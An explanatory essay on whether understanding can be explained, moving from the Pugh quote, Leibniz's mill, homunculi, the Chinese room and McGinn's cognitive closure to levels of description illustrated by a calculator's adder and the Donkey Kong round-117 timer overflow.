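# Can understanding be explained? Self-knowledge, levels of description and the study of minds and machines from their parts

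## What it would mean to explain understanding

Physiologists explain digestion by naming the organs involved and showing what each one does to food, and engineers explain engines in much the same way. Philosophers have long asked whether understanding can be explained like this. Researchers who study brains and artificial neural networks now ask it too. They can record the parts in great detail but often cannot say how the parts produce the behaviour. Understanding here means the ability to grasp how things relate to one another and to use that grasp in new cases. A mechanic understands engines in this sense if she can find the fault in one she has never seen before.

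A popular saying expresses doubt that such an explanation is possible: if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't." Writers commonly credit it to the physicist Emerson M. Pugh (1896–1981), and the evidence is decent but late, since it rests on his son's memory of a remark some forty years old. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, found no printed source earlier than 1977, when George Edgin Pugh put the lines at the head of a chapter of *The Biological Origin of Human Values* and added in a footnote that they were his father's, from around 1938. The father made his career at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, according to the catalogue entry for his memoir, Pugh and Edgin's *Wyoming scientist* (1977). Smith, in *Comments on AI Quotes*, confuses him with another son, Emerson W. Pugh, who developed computer memory at IBM and was a schoolboy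 in 1938. Emerson W. talks about his father's post at Carnegie Tech in ETHW's *Oral-History:Emerson W. Pugh* (2009). The main rival for the credit is the biologist Lyall Watson, to whom people were attributing the line by 1980, and Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* also mentions Ian Stewart and Pat Bahn.

### Three questions

The saying is about a mind that tries to explain itself. Discussions often confuse this with two other questions: whether understanding can be explained by things that lack it, and whether studying the parts of a thinking system is the right way to explain it.

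Few people think that a single nerve cell understands English or that a transistor understands arithmetic. If brains or computers understand anything, they do so through parts that understand nothing, and an explanation has to show how. Philosophers disagree about whether any such explanation could succeed. A visitor with a brain a thousand times larger than ours would face the same problem in examining us, because the problem does not depend on the explainer's intelligence.

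Self-explanation raises a separate difficulty, because the explainer is also the thing being explained. Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, points out that neuroscience is the only field in which the thing being studied, the brain, generates the researcher's understanding of it. He cites the philosopher Colin McGinn, who argued that human minds lack the concepts needed to understand human consciousness and can no more acquire them than an armadillo can acquire mathematics. Pugh's line is about complexity rather than consciousness or missing concepts, and it includes no reason why an explainer must be more complex than what it explains, though the economist Friedrich Hayek later offered one. It also doesn't specify who "we" are. It would be much harder for one person to hold the whole brain in mind at once than for several thousand researchers to divide the work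 and write things down.

The question about parts is one of method. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an MIT working paper on vision, Marr (1976) complained that neurophysiologists had learned much about the individual neuron and very little about what circuits of neurons mean. He argued that a nervous system needs several levels of description, each with its own vocabulary and theory, just as physicists describe heat without writing a wave equation for each particle.

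People can answer these questions in almost any combination. Someone may hold that mindless parts completely explain human understanding, but that no human will ever be able to follow the explanation. Someone else may think that psychologists can explain human thought perfectly well, and will do so through experiments on behaviour without studying neurons.

### Understanding as against knowing facts

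Philosophers distinguish understanding from knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can learn that it is raining just by opening her eyes, even if she knows almost nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more work, and what is understood has structure. It may be as large as a civil war or as small as a spilled cup of coffee, which a person understands by connecting it with the knee that jogged the table. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes the step from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why, and traces back to Aristotle the view that a person takes this step by learning the cause.

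Knowing the cause of something may not be enough to understand it. Duncan Pritchard, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity moves the tides. He thinks she would keep asking questions until she saw how the moon's gravity does this. Several philosophers therefore tie understanding to what a person can do with her knowledge, such as drawing new inferences or anticipating how a change in one part of a system will alter the others. Kareem Khalifa and Emily Sullivan reply that ordinary knowledge involves abilities too, so understanding requires no special mental power. There is less dispute that the "aha" feeling is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Frank Keil's work in psychology suggests that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle,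 when they are badly mistaken.

Right answers are also a poor guide to understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, half of *g* times the time squared, and gets only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Most readers will still feel that EQUATION has the better claim to understand falling objects, but accounts of understanding differ over why. On a model-based account, the reason is that EQUATION contains an explicit relation between time and distance. On an ability-based account, the reason is that EQUATION can give a sensible answer for a time missing from the table, while LOOK-UP can give none.

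Defining understanding as a grasp of connections together with its use in new cases takes something from each account. To explain understanding in this sense, a researcher has to find the inner model, if there is one, and show that the person or machine uses it. Chen and colleagues note that we hesitate to credit a person with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if he commonly misapplies it, whatever his brain may encode.

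### Four things one can do with a pocket calculator

"Explain" needs as much care as "understand". Take a pocket calculator that shows 11 when somebody presses 5 + 6.

It contains thousands of transistors. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can flow between two others. A logic gate is a group of transistors, typically between two and a dozen, whose output voltage depends on its input voltages by a fixed rule. Engineers usually read a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an exclusive-or gate outputs 1 only when exactly one input is 1.

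**Describing.** A complete description of a chip that adds numbers would list every transistor with its position and connections. A technician with a microscope could write this list without knowing what the chip was for, and could read all of it without learning that the chip adds. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) used the example of an IBM 370 running the fast Fourier transform, a standard procedure for finding the frequencies in a signal. He thought it useless to try to understand the procedure through the computer's transistors because that would be too difficult.

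**Simulating.** Suppose the technician gives a programmer her list and the rules for how a transistor behaves. He can write a program that works out the state of every switch, moment by moment, from any sequence of key presses. His simulation will show 11 for 5 + 6, but he may have no idea why. If it takes a minute to do what the chip does in a fraction of a second, he hasn't predicted the chip's answer either, because the chip finishes first. He also doesn't need the full description, since he can leave out the case, the battery and the exact shape of the wires.

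Anyone who can add can predict what a calculator will display for a sum without opening the case. So can someone who has copied a long enough table of sums off the screen. Both will go wrong where the calculator departs from arithmetic, for instance when the answer has too many digits for the display or the battery is low.

**Explaining.** To say why the calculator gives the right sum takes something else. Assume for simplicity that it works in binary throughout. (Many real calculators code each decimal digit separately, which complicates the wiring and leaves the idea alone.) The columns of a number are then worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each column has a small circuit of gates with three inputs, namely the two digits *a* and *b* and the carry *c* from the column on its right. The circuit has two outputs, the digit to write down, *s*, and the carry to pass on, *d*. The designer has arranged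 the gates so that in all eight possible cases

*a* + *b* + *c* = *s* + 2*d*.

In binary addition, a carry takes two from one column and adds one to the next. The next column is worth twice as much, so carrying doesn't change the total. The digits of the result, including any last carry at the left-hand end, must therefore be worth the same as the two numbers added. For example, 5 + 6 is 0101 + 0110. The column worth 4 contains two 1s, so its digit in the result is 0 and a 1 is carried to the column worth 8. The result is 1011, which is 11 in decimal.

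This covers sums that nobody has tried and calculators with any number of columns. It also lets an engineer say what would happen if the device were different. If the engineer cuts the wire that carries from the column worth 4 to the column worth 8, 5 + 6 comes out as 3, eight too few, while 2 + 1 and 8 + 1 still come out right. Chen and colleagues report that, for the philosopher James Woodward, "grasping" a system just means being able to answer questions about what would happen if it were different.

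An engineer can have the explanation without the other achievements. She may not know where any transistor is, and she may never have run a simulation. If the calculator adds two numbers of a hundred digits each, she will know why its answer is right, but she won't know the answer unless she does the sum herself. She does need some facts about the inside, because a calculator that looked up every sum in a stored table would give the same answers, and the explanation about carries would be false for it.

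### How full a full account has to be

Someone who asks for a full account of thinking may want to know every particular state. For the calculator, this would mean the voltage at each transistor at each moment while it adds 5 and 6. For a person, it would mean the whole chain of events that led her to think of her grandmother at ten past four. A less demanding request is for every kind of state the system can be in and the rules by which one kind leads to another, without the history of any particular case. A still less demanding request is for the principle on which the system works, such as carrying in addition. According to *Beyond Complexity* (2011), a chapter on Hayek's psychology, Hayek held that the mind can never fully explain itself and can reach at most an "explanation of the principle".

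Much of the pessimism about explaining the brain applies mainly to the account of every state. Humphries, in The Transmitter, argues that a complete understanding of the brain requires knowledge that is finite, physically within reach and intelligible to us. He calculates that even if each condition has a probability of 0.79, the chance that all three hold is less than one half. The figure is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes the conditions are independent. His more concrete worry is about physical reach, because tracing the causes of behaviour might require recording a large share of the brain's neurons at once while stimulating another large share. If this could be done only with light, the light would scatter, heat the tissue and change the activity under study.

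Researchers looking for a principle might need far less. An engineer could learn how the carry works from two or three columns without looking at the rest. The equation for a column stays the same length however many columns the calculator has, so she does not need to hold the whole device in her head. This is evidence against Pugh's line in its simplest form, although the calculator is a favourable case because its columns are all alike. Nobody can say in advance how much of a brain a short principle will cover.

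### Looking inward and taking apart

One of the two obvious ways to explain how a mind works is introspection, which means forming beliefs about one's own mental states or processes in a way that is unavailable to others. A woman asked how she added 27 and 48 may say that seven and eight make fifteen, so she wrote down the five and carried the one. Her report is already at the level of the principle, and she did not have to examine her neurons to give it. She probably cannot say how "fifteen" came to mind. And since people misjudge how well they understand bicycles, her sincerity does not guarantee that her report is true.

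The other route is mechanistic study, in which the investigator looks for a mechanism, meaning parts organised so that together they produce the behaviour to be explained. Anyone with access to the parts can do this, and one person can study another's brain this way.

Researchers have the best access of all in artificial neural networks. These are programs made up of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, usually with a constant, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Under this rule, a unit with weights of 2 and −1 and no constant that receives 3 and 4 computes 6 − 4 and has an activation of 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −2 and its activation is 0. A unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1 behaves like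 an AND gate when its inputs are only zeros and ones. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

An engineer arranged the calculator's gates with the carry principle in mind, whereas a training procedure sets a network's weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce errors on a set of examples. A programmer can write fewer than a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and end up with millions of weights that nobody chose. Anyone with a copy of the network can list all the weights and simulate it exactly by running it, but there is no principle to look up, because nobody wrote one down.

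Good predictions do not show that a network has found the principle behind its data, either. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on them. The transformer predicted later positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output the gravitational forces, the forces made no sense, and the law of gravitation they implied varied with the portion of the data examined. The essay's interpretation is that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb that worked for every solar system in its training data, which puts it closer to LOOK-UP than to EQUATION. The test is indirect, however. It shows which forces the network produced after the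 further training, but not how the network computes the accurate positions. Finding that out requires tracing the computation through the weights and activations. Neuroscientists who train transformers on recordings of brain activity face the same problem, and in one case researchers fitted a second network to the transformer to search it for features that a person could interpret.

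## Whether parts that do not understand can explain understanding

A pocket calculator can add even though it is built from parts that cannot, which gives some hope of explaining understanding through parts that do not understand. But adding falls far short of understanding, and philosophers since the eighteenth century have given reasons to doubt that minds can be explained in the same way.

Some of those reasons have more to do with conscious experience, such as the taste of coffee or the pain of a burn, than with understanding. Jerry Fodor recalls in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, that philosophers once took it for granted that all thought is conscious, so explaining consciousness would also explain thought. In Fodor's view, Freud changed this by making it plausible that people act on beliefs and wishes they are unaware of. If thought can occur without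 consciousness, an argument against a mechanical explanation of experience may not count against a mechanical explanation of understanding.

### Leibniz's mill

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *Monadology*, a summary of his system that he began in 1714, supposes that there is a machine that thinks, feels and perceives. He then imagines it enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk in, as one walks into a mill. She will find "only parts that work upon one another" and never anything to explain a perception. The argument runs:

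1. If a machine perceives, the shapes and motions of its parts must explain how it does so.
2. A visitor who inspected all the parts would find nothing that explained a perception.
3. So perception does not belong to a machine.

Leibniz thought perception could belong only to a "simple substance", meaning something without parts. Lodge (2014) points out in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* that the example of the mill adds nothing to the premises. It shows how little a theorist has to work with if he allows himself only size, shape and motion. Leibniz's term "perception" covers more than conscious experience. He defines it as a state that represents many things in a single subject, and he criticises the followers of Descartes for ignoring perceptions we are not aware of. If his argument works, it also works against a mechanical explanation of unconscious thought.

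The argument's weak point is its inference that whatever the visitor fails to find is not there. *Leibniz's Mill* (2011), a blog essay, quotes the American philosopher John Searle, who objected that a visitor among water molecules would also find only pieces pushing one another, and nothing to explain why water is liquid. She would be looking at the wrong level, because no single molecule is liquid. Similarly, in a calculator the size of a mill, she would see switches opening and closing, but she would recognize the addition only if she knew which voltages counted as 1s and which gates belonged to which column.

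Charles Landesman, whose reply the essay endorses, points out that the visitor can step back from the molecules and see them moving around one another in a certain way, which is what liquidity is. She still won't see a thought by stepping back from the neurons of a brain. Michael Lockwood considered the suggestion that she does see thoughts but fails to recognise them. He answered on Leibniz's behalf that if she could not recognise an explanation of perception when she met one, nothing she met could explain it.

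Lockwood's answer is too quick when applied to understanding. A visitor who cannot recognise the carry today may recognise it in the same machine after a lesson in binary arithmetic. In a machine that understands, she could also look for an inner model and check whether the machine uses it. She has nothing so definite to look for in the case of conscious experience, and the comparison with water is much weaker there. Searle held, as the essay notes, that every observer can observe liquidity, while only the person who has an experience can access it directly. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, also questions whether thinking is to neurons what liquidity is to molecules.

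Leibniz's mill argument relies on a kind of inference that led him to a wrong conclusion about gravity. Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, compares the mill with a passage on gravity in Leibniz's *New Essays*. Leibniz could conceive of no mechanical process by which matter could attract other matter as Newton described, so he concluded that, miracles aside, matter has no such power. Newton was right about this. Duncan infers only that people are unreliable judges of what has no explanation, not that Leibniz was also wrong about the mind. Leibniz recognized the danger himself, writing in a reply to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, which Lodge quotes, that failing to conceive something does not prove it impossible unless one can show where it conflicts with reason.

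Leibniz did have a reason of that kind, since by his definition a perceiver has no parts, and a machine has parts. Duncan doubts that this could have persuaded a materialist such as John Toland, who had no cause to accept the definition. Leibniz also allowed that mirrors, and perhaps traces in the brain, can represent other things, in the sense of corresponding to them in an orderly way, as a map does to a city. He therefore had no objection to a machine with an inner model of its surroundings, which on some accounts is much of what understanding requires.

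### The interpreter inside

Suppose the visitor to Leibniz's mill found a small man inside who reads the signals from the eyes and ears and works out what they mean. Philosophers call him a homunculus, Latin for "little man". He would not explain how the person understands, because his own understanding would need explaining too. If a theorist explains it by putting a smaller man inside him, the same question comes up about that man, and repeating the answer never explains any understanding.

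The psychologist Fred Attneave defended homunculi around 1960. He pointed out that the regress starts only if the theorist makes the homunculus do everything. Daniel Dennett developed the idea in the 1970s. He proposed replacing the homunculus with a team whose members each have a narrower job and need less intelligence. The theorist then replaces each member with a team of still more limited ones, until the jobs are so simple that a switch can do them. The theorist has then "discharged" the homunculi.

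Suppose someone hears the question "Is there any milk?" and understands it. One part of the mind might pick out the words from the stream of sound, while others work out how the words fit together, search memory for the last look in the fridge and form an answer. None of these parts understands the question as the person does. The part that picks out words might in turn rely on parts that each detect one kind of sound, and these might rely on parts that only indicate which of two signals is stronger, a task that a few transistors can do.

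In Anatoly Mickevich's Soviet science-fiction story "The Game" (1961), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours each student does small calculations on binary numbers and passes the results to a neighbour. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. His main evidence is that the students had no idea what they were doing, but Dennett would expect that of parts at the lowest level. One translated sentence is also poor evidence of understanding. A better test would be how well the students together could translate sentences that nobody had prepared the system for.

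Attneave and Dennett answer the regress. A series of interpreters ends if each is less capable than the one it helps to explain and the last are plain mechanisms. But Attneave and Dennett show only that such a series is possible. Psychologists and neuroscientists have to find out, one ability at a time, whether human understanding really divides in this way.

Dennett also has to assume that nothing remains to explain once the team can do everything the person can do. That assumption is reasonable for understanding, which is a capacity, but much less obvious for experience. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China telephoning one another in the pattern in which neurons fire when someone is in pain, and asked whether the nation would be in pain. A reader who finds that absurd may still accept that a nation connected in this way could solve a problem.

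William Lycan made homunculi part of a general theory, on which a mind is a hierarchy of systems that each have a biological function. Closer to Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism* quotes Thomas Polger and Owen Flanagan, who think this part of his view is now so widely accepted that it no longer sets him apart from other functionalists, the philosophers who define mental states by what they do. *The fallacy of the homuncular fallacy* (2018) argues that homunculi add nothing to such explanations, and that it is not a fallacy to give a part the same capacity as the whole. Physiologists, for example, explained a muscle's contraction by the contraction of its cells, and then explained how the cells contract. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes the case made by Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker, who think that psychological words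 make sense only when applied to a whole animal, so no part of a brain can understand even a little. If they are right, Dennett needs other words for the members of his teams, though he could still say what signals each member receives and what it passes on.

Dennett at first thought of neurons, the lowest level in his scheme, as something like switches, but he later came to see them as living cells that compete for energy and materials. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) suggest that this revision, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), may matter more than he seems to have recognised. The change does not bring back the regress, since a cell that competes for energy still doesn't understand English, but it does mean that an explanation that gets down to neurons has not yet reached parts as simple as switches.

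### The Chinese room

Searle accepted that parts without understanding can produce it. He held that brains are machines and that they understand, although no neuron does. But he denied that running a program is enough for understanding. In a 1980 paper he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he cannot read or even recognise as questions. He follows the rules to pass back correct answers, and the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. His immediate target was the claim that programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the simple stories they answered questions about.

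Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument against it like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

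The most common reply is that Searle looks for understanding in the man, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the "wrong agent". The man does only what a computer's central processor does, and if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book, boxes and scratch paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and converse in Chinese outside the room. He would then be the entire system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

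No one could memorise such a program, but the more important weakness in Searle's answer is its assumption that if anything in his head understands Chinese, then he does. Jack Copeland's counterexample is that processes in our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve those equations ourselves. David Cole and Block think that a Searle who had memorised the program would be more like a case of multiple personality. Cole asks what would happen if someone asked in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?" The reply might mention dumplings on a morning when Searle had toast. It would not be Searle's reply, and nothing in his memory or opinions would have shaped it.

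Cole also reverses the story by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing as it receives and releases chemicals. The neurons would wrongly doubt that together they understood English. A component's view of its own work is therefore poor evidence about what the whole understands, whether the component is a neuron or a man with a rule book.

The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person could, by carrying out a procedure, produce understanding that is not part of his own consciousness. Michael Shaffer objects that the familiar versions of the systems reply assume what they ought to prove. That is a fair objection to anyone who uses the reply to show that the room understands. But as a defence of strong AI, the reply only has to describe something that might be true, and Searle has to rule it out.

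Searle also said almost nothing about how the program works. If the rule book is a huge list of questions and answers, the room resembles the LOOK-UP program with its table of falling times, and there is little reason to credit it with understanding. There is much more reason if the rules are used to build a model of what each story describes and to answer questions from it that the programmer never foresaw. A man who matches shapes could not easily tell which kind of book he had. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, but Searle wanted his conclusion to cover programs that could pass for human in any conversation.

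The example is persuasive largely because readers imagine being Searle, to whom the symbols mean nothing. By 2010 he was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness and "intentionality", the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that the 1980 argument does not directly support this change. If understanding a word requires a conscious sense of its meaning, Searle's report that he has none is strong evidence that he, at least, does not understand the symbols. But if understanding is a capacity, the system he runs could have it even though he lacks that conscious sense.

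### Concepts out of reach

An explanation of the mind might exist and still be beyond us. Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. A favourite illustration of his is the rat, which can learn many mazes but not one where it has to turn at every prime number. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, a paper of 1989, puts the relation between mind and brain among the mysteries. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property. His argument goes roughly as follows:

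1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
2. People could arrive at the concept of this property only by introspection, by observing the brain, or by inference from what they observe.
3. Introspection acquaints people with their experiences but not with how the experiences depend on the brain.
4. Observation shows things laid out in space, and nothing of that sort would make it intelligible why a brain has experiences. Inference from such observations only adds more concepts of the same sort.
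5. So human beings cannot form the concept they need.

McGinn's argument, unlike Hayek's, does not depend on the brain's size or complexity. It also does not depend on the fact that we are studying ourselves, because his premises allow for another kind of mind that could understand us, and perhaps itself.

McGinn's argument is also about experience. In a reply to Patricia Churchland in The New York Review of Books, he rests his case on how consciousness appears to introspection, where it seems quite different in kind from brain activity. A capacity to draw inferences or find faults in engines does not appear to introspection in that way, and psychologists can begin to explain it with concepts they already have, such as rule, memory and inference. McGinn later extended the thesis to free will, the self and meaning. Of these, meaning is the closest to understanding, but he needs reasons beyond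 the strangeness of experience to include it.

Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, notes that McGinn acknowledges that closure is an intuition rather than an argument. The intuition is clearest in the claim that nothing anyone could observe in a brain would make experience intelligible. Arias Domínguez also accuses McGinn of naive empiricism. Physicists, for instance, arrived at the concept of a field without seeing one, and it is hard to be sure in advance which concepts scientists can reach from their observations. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to represent a theory from being unable to understand it in a satisfying way. Many physicists calculate confidently with quantum mechanics and still find it baffling. A true theory of consciousness might likewise satisfy no one, but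 people could still write it down and test it.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett objects that human closure would differ from the closure we know of in other animals. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it cannot understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. People, however, can ask how a brain produces a mind. They can also understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Dennett sees no reason why some set of those sentences should not state the answer.

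This is evidence against closure but does not refute it. We need only the concepts of brain and consciousness to ask how the brain produces consciousness, and McGinn claims that the answer requires another concept, which we lack. Pierre de Fermat could state his last theorem in the 1630s, but Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, used concepts that mathematicians developed only after Fermat's time.

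## One computer described as gates, as instructions and as a program

Nobody knows yet which concepts an explanation of the mind will need, but engineers already have all the concepts needed to explain a computer. They can follow a single event from the voltages in the machine to what a player sees on the screen. The example here is a death in the arcade game *Donkey Kong* (1981), in which the player steers a man called Jumpman to the top of the screen before a timer runs out. By 1982 players had reached round 117 but could not get past it. Jumpman dies there after about eight seconds although nothing has touched him, according to heise online's *Donkey Kong killscreen overcome after 44 years*.

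The cause is the timer calculation, which Fortranm gives in a post on the TASVideos forum as 10 × (level + 4), up to a maximum of 80. Round 117 is the first round of level 22, so the rule gives 260, which the maximum should reduce to 80. But the machine stores the number in a byte, a group of eight binary digits that can't hold a number above 255, so the timer starts at 4 instead.

### Adding with gates

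Engineers call a circuit that adds one column, like those in the pocket calculator, a full adder. Two formulas give its digit *s* and its outgoing carry *d* from the digits *a* and *b* and the incoming carry *c*:

*s* = *a* xor *b* xor *c*

*d* = (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and (*a* xor *b*))

Here "xor" is the exclusive-or gate, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. The first formula gives 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1. The second gives 1 when at least two inputs are 1, which happens when *a* and *b* are both 1, or when only one of them is 1 and the carry in is 1. Five gates are enough because both formulas can use the same *a* xor *b*.

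To add bytes, an engineer connects eight full adders in a row, so that the carry out of each becomes the carry into the next one on its left. When the level is 22, 10 × (level + 4) equals 220 + 40, so a program can finish the calculation by adding those two numbers. The table shows every carry in the addition, which starts in the right-hand column.

| Column worth | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
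|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 (*a*) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 (*b*) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry in (*c*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit (*s*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carry out (*d*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the column worth 16, for example, *a* xor *b* is 1 and the carry in is 1, so the digit is 0 and a carry goes out. The carry out of the leftmost column is worth 256, but there is no ninth column to hold it, so the remaining digits are worth 4.

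The description so far uses only 0s, 1s, gates and the wires between them. It leaves out the exact voltages, the transistors inside each gate and the temperature, so an engineer who wants to know why a chip overheats must go back to currents and voltages. She might find that the supply voltage is too high. A busy program can also heat a chip by making more transistors switch, but she still needs the currents to explain how the switching produces heat.

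If a fault in the circuit makes a sum wrong, she can find the cause by looking at the gates. Suppose the wire that carries from the column worth 16 to the column worth 32 breaks. The sum loses 32 and comes out as 228. The game would then reduce 228 to 80, and Jumpman would have the full time for his climb, which would save him. He dies when the adder works correctly and produces 4. Nothing in the table marks the 4 as a mistake, because every column did what its designer intended.

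### The instruction, the line of code and the round

A programmer who works close to the machine would write the same addition as an instruction such as ADD A, 40, which means "add 40 to the number in register A", a small store inside the processor. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) try out the methods of brain research on a processor of that period and describe how it carries out an instruction. The processor fetches the instruction from memory and decodes it into electrical signals. These switch on the arithmetic logic unit, the part that does sums, which adds the numbers and stores the result. A later instruction may copy the result back to memory.

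Describing the computer as instructions introduces the words "instruction", "register" and "memory", and leaves out the columns and the time the carries take. If every gate takes one unit of time, a carry that starts in the right-hand column of eight full adders needs up to 3 + 7 × 2 = 17 units to come out at the left. Some adders are faster because they work out the carries in advance, but the programmer writes the same ADD for either kind. She can explain the 4 just by saying that a byte that passes 255 starts again from 0.

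In a language further from the machine, the whole rule fits on one line:

timer = min(80, 10 × (level + 4))

where "min" picks the smaller of two numbers. The programmer now has names for the things she cares about, and no longer needs to know which register holds the level or how the machine multiplies by ten. The line explains why the timer starts at 50 on level 1 and stays at 80 from level 4 onwards. Read as ordinary arithmetic, it also predicts 80 on level 22, which is wrong. A programmer could stare at the line for a long time without finding the bug, unless she remembered that the machine would carry it out on bytes.

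Players talk about barrels, ladders, rounds and time. They normally explain Jumpman's death by saying that a barrel hit him or that his time ran out. Atari Compendium's *Donkey Kong* notes that he dies a second or two after the timer reaches zero. "His time ran out" is also the right answer in round 117, and it is enough for anyone who wants to know which rule of the game killed him. To learn why he had so little time, a player has to ask about bytes, though she doesn't need to ask about gates.

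A player who calls himself Kosmic finally got past round 117 in an emulator, a program that imitates the arcade machine on another computer. The emulator contained none of the original chips, but Jumpman still had only about eight seconds. This is good evidence that the fault is in the game's program, not the hardware.

### What, how and in what material

The neuroscientist David Marr sorted descriptions into three levels by the questions they answer. He explains the levels with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982).

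The top level, which Marr calls the computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. He uses shoppers' expectations to explain why a cash register adds rather than multiplies. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in one pile or two, and returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. He says it is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition.

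Marr's four conditions don't quite define ordinary addition. A cash register that worked in single bytes, like the timer in *Donkey Kong*, would meet all four. Goods at 220 and 40 would come to 4 in any order and in any piles, and a refund of 40 would bring the bill back to 220. Marr needs at least one more condition, such as that adding an item with a price always makes the bill larger. His general argument survives this, but a description can evidently be wrong at the top level even if it gets every wire right.

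The second level is the representation and the procedure, or algorithm. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or, in binary, 100101, and the choice affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to recognize in decimal and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The usual procedure for adding Arabic numerals is to start with the right-hand digits and carry when their sum exceeds 9.

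The third level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register. Marr also mentions a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to play noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. The same program can run on physically different parts, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

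Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so a researcher has to work out which level a given fact belongs to. The afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb belongs mainly to the physical mechanism of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two positions. Some network in the brain presumably has two stable states, but Marr doubted that an explanation would satisfy anyone unless it mentioned that the drawing fits two different cubes.

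He also used the distinction in his own research. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two procedures for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain uses something roughly like the second procedure, not the first. Their account of what the brain has to compute stayed the same throughout.

Marr wrote that trying to understand perception through neurons alone is like trying to understand bird flight "by studying only feathers". People need to understand aerodynamics to make sense of the structure of feathers and the shapes of wings. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He came to think that even if this was correct, nobody could learn from it how to program a mechanical arm. Feathers still need to be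 studied, as his word "only" implies, because someone who knew only aerodynamics would not know whether birds fly with feathers or, like bats, with skin.

Marr's levels depend on which part of the computer an investigator is studying. For the timer, the material is the processor, and the answer to "why" is partly commercial, because arcade games were made hard to keep players putting in coins. She can also ask Marr's questions about the processor's own adder, which computes sums of bytes through a chain of carries in transistors. The number of levels can vary too, and Marr's 1976 working paper had four because it treated the choice of particular mechanisms for an algorithm separately from the hardware they are made of.

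### Newell's knowledge level

In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1981) distinguished levels by what the system processes at each one: electrons at the bottom, then currents and voltages, then bits, then the symbols that programs work on. Each level has its own components, rules for combining them and laws for how the whole behaves. Newell required every level to be defined both on its own and in terms of the level below, and the two definitions to agree. For example, a programmer can learn from a manual what the ADD instruction does, and an engineer can show how gates carry it out.

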